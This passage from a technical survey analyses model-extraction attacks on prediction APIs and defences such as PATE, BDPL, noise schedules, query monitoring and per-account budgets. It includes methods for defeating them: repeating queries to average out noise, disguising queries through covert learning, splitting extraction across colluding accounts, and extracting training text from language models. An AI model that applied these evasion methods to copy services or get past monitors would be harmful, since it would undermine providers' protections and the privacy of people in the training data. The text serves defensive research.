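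*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, draws the same distinction, noting that an extractor can still copy the function of a differentially private model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) tested this in *AUTOLYCUS*. Their attack copies decision trees, logistic regression and other simple models using the labels and explanations a service returns for each prediction. When they added Laplace noise to the target's training data, the decision boundaries hardly moved and the attack still worked. However, they tried only values of ε from 1 to about 1.1, and the explanations gave their extractor more information than PATE would.

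Private training can still affect extraction indirectly, because it changes the model. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) sets up a test of this for models that run on servers near the devices they serve. The attacker takes over a device, sends its sensor readings to the model as queries, and sees only the top class. The experiment varies the noise in private training while holding the number of queries fixed. Whether the noise helps depends on the model and the attack, so a provider would have to measure the effect rather than infer it from ε.

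Tramèr and colleagues suggested that differential privacy would be more suitable if applied to the model's parameters. Adjacent inputs would then be two models with slightly different parameters, and an extractor's queries should not reveal which one the provider had deployed. They left open how to do this and how large a privacy budget it would need. Some later defences change the definition of adjacency, but PATE's proof still concerns training records.

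### What each answer costs

The mismatch also shows in how PATE measures the privacy loss from each answer. For Gaussian noise, Papernot and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, which makes the losses from many answers easier to add up. Let P(a) be the probability of answer a with one training set and Q(a) its probability with an adjacent one. The Rényi divergence of order λ, for λ greater than 1, is

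D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln Σ Q(a) · (P(a)/Q(a))^λ

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. A higher λ gives more weight to answers that are much more likely with one training set than with the other. A procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order λ with cost r if the divergence is at most r for every adjacent pair.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gives a privacy loss of λ/2σ² for adding Gaussian noise to a number that one record can change by at most 1. In PATE, one teacher can change two vote counts, so publishing the whole noisy histogram would have a privacy loss of λ/σ². The provider publishes only the winning class, which is post-processing and cannot increase the loss. Each GNMax answer therefore has a privacy loss of at most λ/σ², or 0.000625λ at σ = 40.

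If one teacher switches to the runner-up in the two-class 117–99 vote, the divergence of order 2 between the answers before and after the switch is about 0.00077. The general bound is higher, at 0.00125, because it must also cover the case where the provider publishes the noisy counts.

Costs of the same order add up, so n answers cost at most nλ/σ². To convert the total into an ordinary ε, the provider adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) and chooses the λ that gives the smallest result:

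ε = n/σ² + (2/σ) · √(n ln(1/δ))

This worst-case figure assumes nothing about how the teachers vote. Papernot and colleagues obtained much lower totals by taking the votes into account. They prove a second bound on a query's privacy loss, which applies when the flip rate is at most q and approaches zero as q does. They use whichever bound is lower.

The table compares the worst-case formula, applied to the answers in their 2018 experiments, with the totals they published.

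| Dataset | Answers | ε from the worst-case formula | ε published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 286 | 3.0 | 1.97 |
| Adult | 524 | 4.2 | 1.90 |
| SVHN | 3,098 | 12.3 | 4.96 |
| Glyph | 10,762 | 10.0 | 2.03 |

The published totals also include the privacy loss from the threshold tests that decide which queries to refuse, so the reduction for the answers themselves is slightly larger than the table shows. A total that depends on the teachers' votes also depends on the private data, so publishing it could leak information. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to the total before release, which increases it by less than half.

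### Why a cheap answer can be a valuable one

Lowering the bound when teachers agree makes sense for privacy but would be wrong for a measure of model theft. The next table applies the two bounds to a unanimous vote and to the four MNIST votes discussed earlier, with ten classes and σ = 40. It uses order 9, which is close to the best choice for 286 answers in the worst-case formula.

| Votes for the leader | Votes for the runner-up | Bound on the flip rate | Privacy cost at order 9 |
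|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.00002 |
| 214 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.00035 |
| 183 | 17 | 0.9% | 0.0025 |
| 144 | 38 | 10% | 0.0056 |
| 117 | 99 | 56% | 0.0056 |

The unanimous vote adds about 250 times less privacy loss than the most contested one. Yet its answer gives the extractor a label that is almost certainly the true winner of the vote and probably the correct class. That label can carry nearly 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten classes. If the extractor already knows that the contested digit is a 2 or a 3, the noisy answer gives only about 0.05 bits of information about which of the two has more teacher votes.

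The value of an answer also depends on what the copy has already learned. A unanimous label for an image that the copy already classifies correctly adds little, though the privacy loss is the same as for a new image. Contested inputs are worth more than their 0.05 bits to an attacker who wants to map the decision boundary exactly, so for this attacker a high privacy loss does coincide with a useful answer.

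*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses PATE's privacy loss to measure extraction despite this mismatch. It likens the extractor's copy to PATE's student and finds that the queries in many attacks accumulate privacy loss faster than those of ordinary customers. This result depends on how those attackers choose their queries. An extractor with realistic images would mostly send inputs on which the teachers agree, so its measured privacy loss would be low.

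### Extending the guarantee to the whole model

Differential privacy can also protect groups of records. A provider might therefore try to extend PATE's guarantee from one teacher to all of them, so that an observer could not tell the deployed ensemble from a completely different one.

Bun and Steinke show that if changing one record shifts a procedure's output distribution by a Rényi divergence of at most ρλ at every order λ, changing k records shifts it by at most k²ρλ. In PATE, changing k records in k different parts of the data can change k votes. Two of the vote counts can then move by k each, and the privacy loss under Gaussian noise grows with the square of the change.

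The table shows the result for one answer at σ = 40, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Teachers that may change their votes | Cost at order λ | ε for a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000625λ | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0625λ | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.6λ | 10 |
| 250 | 39λ | 81 |

With an ε of 81, the probability of an answer can differ between two ensembles by a factor of about 10³⁵, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Even the bound in the row for ten teachers does little to prevent extraction, because two ensembles that differ in only ten votes have the same winner on every input with a margin above 20 votes. Hiding which of the two the provider uses therefore does not hide how it classifies most images.

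The k² rule is exact if the provider publishes the noisy counts, but only an upper bound if the provider returns just the winning class. With two classes, one can calculate the true figure. Suppose all 250 teachers vote "fox" in one ensemble and "dog" in the other. The first returns "fox" all but about five times in a million, and the second returns it about five times in a million. A single answer then has an ε of about 12.2, far below the bound of 81. But "fox" is still about 200,000 times as likely from the first ensemble as from the second, so one answer is enough to tell them apart almost perfectly.

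Better accounting cannot solve this, because a customer who wants to know whether a picture shows a fox also needs the two ensembles to give different answers. Let p be the probability that a unanimous vote returns the right one of two classes, and suppose the noise treats both classes alike. If the guarantee has to cover every possible change in the votes, and δ is zero, then

p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p), so p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

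With ε = 0.1 per answer, the label is right at most 52.5% of the time, even when every teacher agrees. With ε = 1, the limit is 73%. A service would need an ε of at least 2.9 per answer to return the right label 95% of the time.

With Gaussian noise, the provider could reduce the privacy loss from changing all 250 votes to the current loss from changing one by raising σ from 40 to 10,000. With two classes, a unanimous vote would then return the correct class 50.7% of the time. By Angluin and Laird's formula, an extractor would need about 5,000 times as many labels as without noise, but no customer would pay for answers barely better than chance.

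### Individual records and what they have in common

Bun and Steinke also bound how much information an answer carries about the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset has n entries, and changing any one of them changes the answer's distribution by a Rényi divergence of at most ρλ for every order λ > 1. The answer then carries at most ρn² nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the entries are statistically independent, the bound falls to ρn nats.

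For PATE, one can treat each teacher's share of the data as a single entry, so that n = 250 and ρ = 1/1,600. If the shares are independent, an answer carries at most 0.23 bits of information about them. If the shares are dependent, the bound rises to 56 bits, which adds nothing because a ten-class label can carry at most 3.32 bits.

Whether the teachers' shares of the data are independent depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows exactly how foxes and dogs differ, one teacher's photographs reveal nothing further about another's. The only uncertainty is which photographs each teacher happened to get, and PATE's answers reveal very little about that. If the observer doesn't know what a fox looks like, the shares are strongly related, because each contains evidence about the same animals. The stronger limit then no longer applies, and a few hundred answers can be enough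 to teach the observer the difference. An extractor wants this kind of knowledge, which comes from what the records have in common, whereas PATE protects the ways in which they differ.

### A related gap for training text

Research on language models has found a similar gap for a different kind of extraction. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) studies attackers who try to extract passages of a model's training data, such as emails or pages of a book, rather than copy the model itself.

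Liu and colleagues prove that a differential privacy guarantee does not by itself keep the risk of such reproduction low. Let p₀ be the chance of guessing a passage from general knowledge of the language, without the private model. With ε-differential privacy and δ = 0, the chance of recovering the passage from the model is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

With ε = 0.1, a passage with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about 1.1 in a million. But if the passage is so well known that p₀ is already 90%, the bound is 91%. Differential privacy limits how much the private data can add to the chance, while a copyright holder may care about the total chance. Similarly, when PATE's teachers clearly agree on the label "fox", the ensemble would almost certainly return it whichever single record changed.

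Researchers have proposed a separate guarantee for text, called (l, b)-inextractability. A service satisfies it if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. This guarantee is stated in queries, as a guarantee against copying a model would also have to be, but it does not bound how well a copy would perform.

In one set of experiments, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained with differential privacy on a collection of company emails. This made passages harder to extract, but lowering ε brought only limited further gains, especially for ten-token passages. Training a model specifically to avoid reproducing text had a larger effect in a separate test on books. At b = 32, or about 4.3 billion queries, 20% of passages were extractable from Meta's original Llama-3.1-8B model, compared with 0.4% from a version tuned to follow instructions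 and then to avoid repeating its training text.

### What a copy inherits

PATE's privacy guarantee for the training records still applies to the extractor's copy, because training on the noisy labels is post-processing. If the labels satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1.97 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so does the copy, even if the extractor adds its own unlabelled images or publishes the parameters.

This makes extraction much less useful to an attacker who wants a copy in order to learn about the training data, because a copy made from PATE's answers can reveal no more about a single record than the answers did. The guarantee places no limit on the copy's accuracy, so it does not hinder someone who wants free predictions or a spam filter to practise against.

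The copy's privacy guarantee is the one for all the answers used to train it, which may be weaker than the guarantee for any one account. Suppose two customers each collect 286 MNIST labels and train one copy on both sets. The worst-case formula gives an ε of about 3.0 for each set, but about 4.4 for the copy. To promise the people in the training data a fixed ε whatever the customers do, the provider has to count every answer it gives to anyone.

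The guarantee also does not cover records that the extractor adds. If someone copies a hospital's classifier by querying it with a second hospital's scans, PATE protects the first hospital's patients, but the copy could still memorise and leak the second hospital's scans.

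## Noise and guarantees aimed at the model itself

PATE hides individual records because its guarantee makes it hard to tell apart two training sets that differ in one record. A provider who wants to hide the model could apply the same kind of guarantee to a different pair. In 2019 Zheng and colleagues chose pairs of inputs near the decision boundary, because many extraction attacks search for that boundary. Their defence, the boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), sits between the model and the API and partly randomises the labels of inputs close to the boundary.

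### A zone of random labels

The original BDPL works with two classes, as in a spam filter. The provider chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer than Δ to the boundary falls in a sensitive zone. Outside the zone, customers get the model's true label. Inside it, the provider reverses the label with probability

flip rate = ½ − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

When ε is small, the true label is only slightly more likely than the wrong one.

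The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* notes that it is hard to tell which inputs are near the boundary of a deep network, because no formula describes the boundary. Zheng and colleagues shift the input by Δ in both directions along each of its d features and run the model on the 2d shifted versions. If any of them gets a different label, the input is in the zone. The provider can stop at the first difference, but an input far from the boundary needs every test, and Zheng and colleagues expect most customers' inputs to be far from it. For such an input, returning one label for a 784-pixel MNIST image takes 1,568 extra predictions.

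The guarantee concerns any two inputs in the zone. Write y₁ and y₂ for their true labels. Whatever two labels the API returns,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | the returned labels] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | the returned labels] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.01, an extractor that sees the same label for two queries can raise its estimated probability that the true labels match from 50% to only 50.25%. This assumes that the extractor had no earlier reason to expect a match.

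Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, report that the BDPL experiments used ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.125, with each feature ranging from −1 to 1. They give the flip rate as 0.48, but the formula in both papers gives 0.465. The difference matters because both rates are close to one half. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a flip rate of 0.48 multiplies the number of labels an extractor needs by 625, while a rate of 0.465 multiplies it by 200. For BDPL in general, the multiplier is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 2/ε when ε is small.

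Zheng and colleagues' definition limits what two answers reveal about two labels, not what thousands of answers reveal together. It therefore does not support their claim that an attacker cannot find the boundary within the zone however many queries it sends. Suppose an extractor sends 1,000 slightly different inputs from one small part of the zone, all on the same side of the boundary. About 535 of the labels will be right, and the more common label will be the true one nearly 99% of the time. BDPL's cache of past answers does not prevent this, because no two inputs are identical.

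The stated ε also overstates the protection. If the true label counts as the private record, the ordinary definition of differential privacy gives each answer an ε of about 0.14, fourteen times the stated value. These privacy losses add up over inputs that share a label, and BDPL has no privacy budget that would make it stop answering.

The zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, so if the boundary is flat, the extractor could look for the two edges where labels stop varying and place its own boundary halfway between them. Zheng, Ye and colleagues assume in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, the journal version of their paper, that the attacker knows the defence's settings, which would include the width of the zone.

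The journal version also extends BDPL to more than two classes by randomising between the model's class and the class on the other side of the nearby boundary. Another variant has no sharp cutoff and can change labels anywhere, though most changes fall close to the boundary. This is similar to PATE, where the flip rate falls gradually as the voting margin grows.

### How well BDPL worked

Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on classifying mushrooms as poisonous or edible and on predicting income from the Adult census records. The deployed models were logistic regressions and neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The extractor knew the type of model and used line search, which searches the line between two differently labelled inputs for the point where the label changes.

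According to Xian and colleagues, the API returned the true label for around 90% of the extractor's first 1,000 queries, and the copies had a fidelity of around 62%. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, the first figure fell towards 80% and the second rose towards it. Random guessing between two classes would match the original about half the time, so a fidelity of around 62% means that BDPL slowed the attack considerably.

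The fall from 90% to 80% true labels probably overstates the harm to ordinary customers. At a flip rate of 0.465, a 20% error rate would mean that about 43% of queries fell inside the zone. That is plausible for an extractor searching for the boundary, but much less so for customers sending everyday inputs.

Later papers were more critical. Yan and colleagues wrote that Zheng and colleagues' experiments showed fidelity close to 90% with many queries, whereas Xian and colleagues cited 80% from the same experiments. In their attacks on BDPL, both Yan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used ε = 1, which lowers the flip rate to 16%. At that setting, an extractor that sends an input five times and keeps the most common answer recovers the model's original answer 97% of the time. At ε = 0.01, it would need about 540 repeats to reach 95%. The 88% fidelity that Li and colleagues reached by repeating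 queries is therefore evidence only against a much weaker version of BDPL, without its cache.

### Adding noise as queries accumulate

These critics blamed BDPL's fixed privacy budget, which lets an extractor average out the noise. In 2020, each group proposed a defence that changes the noise as queries arrive.

In Yan and colleagues' monitoring-based mechanism, the provider estimates how much a user has already learned. It joins each query to its answer, measures how strongly the result correlates with the training records, and subtracts any overlap with earlier queries. The total is the estimated leakage L. The provider also sets the largest leakage T that it will accept, and chooses the privacy budget for the next answer as

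ε for the next answer = √(p · (T − L))

where p is a constant that makes the budget run out as L reaches T. By this formula, the budget per answer is still 71% of its starting value when half the permitted leakage has occurred. It is 32% at nine tenths of the limit and then falls quickly to zero. In combination with BDPL, a falling ε pushes the flip rate in the zone towards one half.

The monitor tracked extraction fairly well in one example with a spam filter. When the copy's true fidelity was 69.9%, the monitor estimated 60.7%, compared with 29.5% for an earlier method that uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the deployed model. At a true fidelity of 89.9%, the monitor estimated 82.4% and the earlier method 60.0%.

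Yan and colleagues tested the defence against the repeated-query attack, using logistic regressions and small neural networks on four datasets. Copies of models protected only by BDPL exceeded 80% in both accuracy and fidelity, while the new mechanism held the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. Depending on the settings, the deployed model was 84% to 96% accurate after 20,000 queries. The researchers acknowledge that the defence mainly slows extraction, and they leave attacks split across several accounts largely to future research. Tracking the total leakage across all accounts would counter such attacks, but ordinary customers' queries would then increase the noise for everyone.

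Li and colleagues designed their high-dimensional Gaussian mechanism for linear and logistic regression. For a model with n inputs, the provider sorts incoming queries at random into groups of n + 1, just enough to solve for the parameters, and adds random queries if a group is too small. The provider then finds the least noise that would distort, by a chosen amount, the parameters an attacker could calculate from that group, and adds it to both the inputs and the outputs. The size of the noise varies from group to group, so answers to a repeated query no longer come from one fixed distribution.

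In tests with up to 20,000 queries, copies of the protected logistic regressions agreed with the originals on only about 50% of inputs, and more queries did not increase agreement. Even with a privacy budget 20 times the usual size, agreement stayed between 55% and 63%. Customers still got the right label about 86% of the time.

The gap between 86% for customers and 50% for the copy is suspiciously large. An extractor that trained a classifier on labels that are 86% correct should do far better than chance, unless the errors follow a misleading pattern. The attack in these tests instead averaged repeated answers and solved equations, a method very sensitive to errors in the averages. The defence was built to defeat this calculation, so the results show that it stops the repeated-query attack but are only weak evidence about ordinary distillation. Li and colleagues also note that their search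 for the right noise takes a lot of computation for models with many inputs and that the method does not easily extend to other kinds of model.

### Weighing users' losses against the copy's

A defence is easy to overrate if its evaluation reports only how badly the copy performs, so Xian and colleagues plot each pairing of a defence and an attack on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how often users receive the deployed model's true answer, and the vertical axis shows the copy's fidelity. On the 45-degree line, the defence harms users and the copy equally. A provider wants results below the line, where the defence harms the copy more.

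In one simulation, the defence used a sine wave to distort the scores of a linear classifier with three inputs. When the extractor's queries were balanced between the two classes, users received the true answer 86% of the time, while the copy reached a higher fidelity of 92%. With a gentler wave and queries mostly from one class, the figures were 98% for users and 90% for the copy. The result depends on the extractor's queries as well as the strength of the distortion.

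Xian and colleagues prove that, under one kind of defence, an extractor's average fidelity equals the accuracy of the labels users receive. Suppose the API picks one of two labels at random for 20% of inputs and returns the true label for the rest, so users get the correct label 90% of the time. A second possible model that gives the opposite label to each of those 20% of inputs, and agrees with the deployed model on the rest, would fit the API's answers equally well. An extractor that looks only for the best fit has to choose between the two models at random, so its copy has a fidelity of either 100% or 80%, with an average of 90%.

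The proof requires the second model to be one that the extractor might consider. In BDPL, that model would have to swap the labels on both sides of the boundary, but only within the zone. A linear classifier cannot do this because it changes class only once. If the copy is linear, the defence can at best make the extractor put the boundary somewhere else in the zone. Even with its boundary at the very edge, the copy would be wrong on only about half of the zone's inputs. That equals the users' loss, and any boundary closer to the middle gives the copy a smaller loss than the users have.

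The other condition is that the labels in the zone are pure coin tosses. At ε = 0.01, BDPL's labels are close to this, which may explain why the results moved towards the line. But the flip rate is still below one half, and Xian and colleagues also prove that an extractor with enough data recovers the deployed model exactly if this holds for every input. BDPL would therefore stay near the line only temporarily, because the copy would keep improving as the extractor collected more data. Users would keep getting the same share of wrong labels.

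A two-class PATE ensemble has the same weakness, as described earlier. More generally, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that any defence that changes labels amounts to returning a wrong label with some probability. They describe an extraction strategy for which, at a given level of noise, this raises the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor.

### The limits of watching queries

A provider could leave users' answers unchanged and only watch for suspicious queries, blocking whoever sends them. One such defence, PRADA, checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow the bell curve typical of ordinary use. Yan and colleagues point out that an attack on a simple model may finish before the attacker has sent enough queries for this test to work.

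A more general limit comes from a 2023 theorem that applies to any defence that cuts off clients based on the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they copy the model. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

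The proof uses covert learning, in which an extractor disguises its queries as ordinary random ones, then uses secret information to combine the answers and learn the model. To detect the disguise without that secret, the provider would have to solve a problem called learning parity with noise, which means finding a hidden string of bits from clues that are sometimes wrong. Each clue gives whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Cryptographers believe this problem is extremely hard, and the theorem assumes that even algorithms with slightly less than exponential running time cannot solve it.

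Some monitors may still work in practice despite the theorem. A clumsy extractor may be easy to detect, and the attack requires the attacker to construct inputs freely. An extension to other input distributions still assumes that the features vary independently, and it covers only models that depend on very few of them. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the result does not provide a ready-made attack on image classifiers.

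It also covers only defences that leave the answers unchanged. PATE and BDPL fall outside it because they add noise. A service that makes suspicious clients do extra computation also falls outside it. Yan and colleagues' mechanism changes the answers too, but it relies on a monitor to determine when, and a well-disguised extractor might keep the noise low by appearing to learn little.

### Wrong answers for unusual inputs

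Another group of defences adds noise mainly to the answers for inputs that ordinary customers would rarely send. Adaptive misinformation, a defence from 2020, uses the model's confidence to estimate how closely an image resembles the training data. If the resemblance is close, the customer receives almost the normal scores. The less familiar the image looks, the more the API mixes in the output of a second model, which the provider has trained to give wrong answers.

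The 2021 ensembles of diverse models mentioned earlier serve the same purpose without a detector. A function of the input selects which model answers, so a small change to an unusual image can route it to a model that gives a different answer. Repeating a query gives the same answer because the selection depends only on the input.

Both defences can lie well below the 45-degree line if the extractor has only unrelated or artificial images, because most of the wrong answers then go to the extractor and very few go to customers. They offer little protection against an extractor with realistic inputs, because its queries resemble those of customers and get the same treatment. For example, a competitor using photographs from the web to copy a hospital's scan classifier would get misleading labels, but another hospital could send its own scans and get the normal ones.

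*BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) formalises this intuition in two theorems. In its setting, the provider deploys an altered version of its model, which must stay close to the true model on customers' inputs while making any copy as different from the true model as possible. If the extractor's inputs cover the same region as the customers' and its copy can take any form the altered model can, then with enough data the extractor can reproduce the altered model exactly. The provider has already limited that model's average error on customers' inputs, so the copy's error has the same limit and the defence cannot make the copy any worse than the service itself.

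The other theorem covers the opposite case, in which the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The provider can then keep its answers accurate for customers while making them arbitrarily wrong on the extractor's inputs. For models that predict a number, the copy's error has no upper limit. In experiments, Mori and colleagues also found that their defence compared well with existing ones when the extractor's inputs differed greatly from the customers'. However, it requires the provider to know a good deal about the extractor's model and training method.

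PATE's noise has a greater effect on unusual inputs only because the teachers tend to disagree about them, since PATE does not check whether an input is unusual. Confident-GNMax refuses many of these queries instead of returning a wrong label. A provider could try to strengthen this effect by training the teachers to disagree on unusual images, as in an ensemble of diverse models. But if each teacher learned to differ from the others, one training record could influence many votes, and PATE's privacy guarantee would no longer hold. It might be safer to give each teacher its own random labels for a set of public, unrelated images, which would not pass private information between teachers, though this would still do nothing against an extractor with realistic inputs.

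### What BDPL and PATE each guarantee

BDPL and PATE both use the language of differential privacy, but their guarantees have little in common.

| | PATE | BDPL |
|---|---|---|
| What is hard to tell apart | Two training sets that differ in one record | Whether two inputs in the zone have the same true label |
| Where noise changes the label | Mainly where the teachers' vote is close | Only within a distance Δ of the boundary |
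| Flip rate | Falls as the voting margin grows | The same throughout the zone |
| Limit on queries | The privacy budget | None |
| Protection for training records | Yes | No |

BDPL does not protect training records. Outside the zone, it returns the exact label, even if that label depends heavily on one person's data. Even within the zone, the guarantee applies to a fixed model and does not cover differences in the data used to train it.

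Neither guarantee caps a copy's accuracy, but in BDPL the size of the zone limits how much fidelity the defence can take away. If 4% of customers' inputs fall in the zone, a copy that has learned the labels outside it has a fidelity of at least 96%, even if it is wrong about every input inside. To hold such a copy to 80% fidelity, the provider would have to widen the zone until it held at least 20% of customers' inputs. At ε = 0.01, about 9% of the labels customers receive would then be wrong, and the extractor could still improve its copy by sending more queries. PATE's ε does not allow this calculation, because the same value can apply to an ensemble whose teachers agree on almost every input and to one whose teachers often disagree.

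## The privacy budget as a query limit and as a price

PATE's privacy budget limits how many answers a provider can give, and so how many an extractor can collect, but ε doesn't bound how good a copy can be. The limit on answers may hinder an extractor more than the noise does.

### How many answers the budget allows

At σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the worst-case formula from the discussion of privacy accounting becomes

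ε ≈ T/1600 + 6.8 √(T/1600)

where T is the number of answers. A total ε of 8 allows about 1,700 answers. This is already a loose guarantee, since e⁸ is about 3,000. A million answers would bring ε to about 795, which protects nobody. To give a million answers and keep ε at 8, the provider would need a σ of about 980, almost four times the number of teachers in a 250-teacher ensemble.

The table shows what happens when a provider adds noise to answer more queries at ε = 8. It assumes a service with two classes and 250 teachers that all agree. The last column uses Angluin and Laird's formula to estimate how many noise-free labels would be as useful to an extractor as the full set of noisy answers.

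| Answers allowed | Noise scale σ | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 40 | under 0.001% | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 3.5% | 8,600 |
| 100,000 | 310 | 28% | 19,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 980 | 43% | 21,000 |

Adding noise to raise the query limit helps the extractor. Customers get many more wrong labels, while an extractor that collects all the answers can learn about twelve times as much as before. With ten classes, the labels would be wrong even more often at σ = 980, where a unanimous vote would return the right digit only about one time in seven. For a fixed ε, the better defence is to add little noise and stop answering queries early.

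### How much agreement helps

The worst-case formula would have allowed about 120 answers each for MNIST and Adult, 610 for SVHN and 530 for Glyph at the ε that Papernot and colleagues published for each dataset. Their analysis took the votes into account and allowed between 2 and 20 times as many answers, with the largest gain on Glyph.

The next table applies their bounds to some simple cases to show how much the gain depends on the queries. It again uses ε = 8 and σ = 40, with 250 teachers and ten classes.

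| How the teachers vote | Answers allowed |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 1,700 |
| Always 214 for the leader and 8 for the runner-up | 19,000 |
| Unanimous on 99% of queries, split 117 to 99 on the rest | 105,000 |
| Always unanimous | 310,000 |

Even if the teachers agreed on every query, a million answers would bring ε to about 20. If the teachers are split on one query in a hundred, the provider can answer only a third as many queries within the same budget.

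Confident-GNMax refuses many queries on which the teachers disagree, but at the MNIST setting of σ₁ = 150, its threshold tests alone would use up a privacy budget of ε = 8 after about 47,000 queries.

The provider also cannot safely close the API when the lower total reaches 8, because the timing would reveal something about the teachers' votes. Making the total safe to publish raised the expected MNIST figure from 2.00 to 2.52. The simplest safe choice for a live service is to fix the number of answers in advance with the worst-case formula, but this gives up the extra answers that agreement among the teachers would allow.

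### Customers need more answers than an extractor does

A cap of 1,700 answers would have cut off PATE's SVHN student, but not the MNIST or Adult students. It would also make the business unviable, because at the 50 cents per thousand predictions that Google charged in 2016, the provider would earn only 85 cents before it had to close the API or train new teachers on fresh data. A public service has to answer far more queries, and a few thousand answers can be enough to train a good copy.

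A larger ensemble can answer more queries. If the provider doubles both the number of teachers and σ, the noise stays the same relative to the votes, but the budget covers four times as many answers. To give a million answers at ε = 8 with the relative noise of the MNIST ensemble, a provider would need about 6,100 teachers. If each still trained on 240 images, the service would need about 1.5 million training images instead of 60,000. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) gives a similar rule for private prediction in general, in which the number of answers grows at most with the square of the training set's size.

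In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) prove that a private prediction service that answers queries forever using only its original training set would need as much data as it takes to train a private model that can be released publicly. One way to see why is that someone could train a model on the unlimited answers, as an extractor does, and that model would also be private because post-processing preserves privacy.

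Their own method avoids the limit by learning from customers' queries. The provider trains classifiers on separate parts of its data and answers by a private majority vote. At the end of each round, it relabels that round's queries and trains the next round's classifiers on them. The training set keeps growing because the provider can answer more queries in a round than it had training examples. The method must also protect the privacy of the queries, and its accuracy guarantee holds only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. In general, it is also too slow to run. If it became practical, it would remove the limit for extractors as well as customers.

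*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) addresses queries that an adversary chooses. The service uses its privacy budget only when the vote is nearly evenly split. It then returns a random label and retrains its classifiers to agree with that label, which leaves fewer possible disagreements later. The training data needed grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of queries, while the standard method needs data in proportion to the square root of that number.

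When the adversary can adapt its queries to earlier answers, Yan's result covers only linear classifiers, and the data needed grows roughly as d^5.5 for d input features. For 64 features, that is more than eight billion labelled examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The method is therefore far from practical, but it would use almost none of the privacy budget on clear inputs.

### One cap for everyone or one for each account

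The provider has to count every answer it gives to anyone, so the cap must be global, and an extractor can't get around it by opening more accounts. But all customers then share one limited supply of answers. If 100 customers split 1,700 answers evenly, each would get 17. One hostile user could shut the service down by sending contested inputs until the budget ran out.

A separate cap for each account prevents this but gives more answers to anyone with several accounts. If each account has an ε of 8, an extractor who wants 8,000 labels needs five accounts. Pooling also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the worst-case formula, ten accounts that have used their whole budget have a combined ε of about 32, and a hundred have about 174.

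*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) models this problem for services where a language model looks up private documents. Its attackers know the limits, keep each account within them and combine the answers. In that model, each account's budget resets every period, like a monthly allowance. For PATE, such a reset would not undo earlier privacy loss. For a single account, twelve monthly allowances of ε = 8 combine to a total ε of about 37.

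Per-customer budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (2025) studies a system for measuring online advertising in which the browser keeps a budget for each advertiser and a global limit as a backup. It finds that one advertiser's results can reveal more than its own budget permits, because the usual proofs leave out behaviour that affects how the data is generated or queried. PATE could also combine a limit for each account with a global limit. The account limit would stop one customer from using up all the available answers, but only the global limit would maintain the privacy guarantee.

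Account limits do little to stop organised extraction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Caliber* that Anthropic has reported campaigns with more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A provider might look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but the extractor can make each account look normal.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests detection of 50 colluding accounts that each send as many queries as a typical account in the same week, so any sign of the attack can appear only in patterns across accounts. The colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. They would make up only 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000, where they would probably be harder to find.

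### Charging for the privacy loss

A provider could use the privacy loss to set a price instead of a limit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that extraction undermines per-query pricing when making a copy costs less than paying for predictions. At 50 cents per thousand answers, the 286 labels for PATE's MNIST student would cost about 14 cents. If training the copy cost little, anyone who expected to need more than a few hundred predictions would save money by making one.

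Charging for each query in proportion to its privacy loss would not solve this, because inputs on which the teachers agree would cost far less than those on which they disagree. A doctor with one difficult scan would pay the high price, while an extractor with a collection of ordinary scans would mostly pay the low one.

Dziedzic and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2022 that requires users to spend computing time instead of money. The provider returns its ordinary model's exact labels, so users lose no accuracy, but the training records get no privacy guarantee. The provider also trains a PATE ensemble on the same data, but uses the teachers' votes only to estimate the privacy cost of each query.

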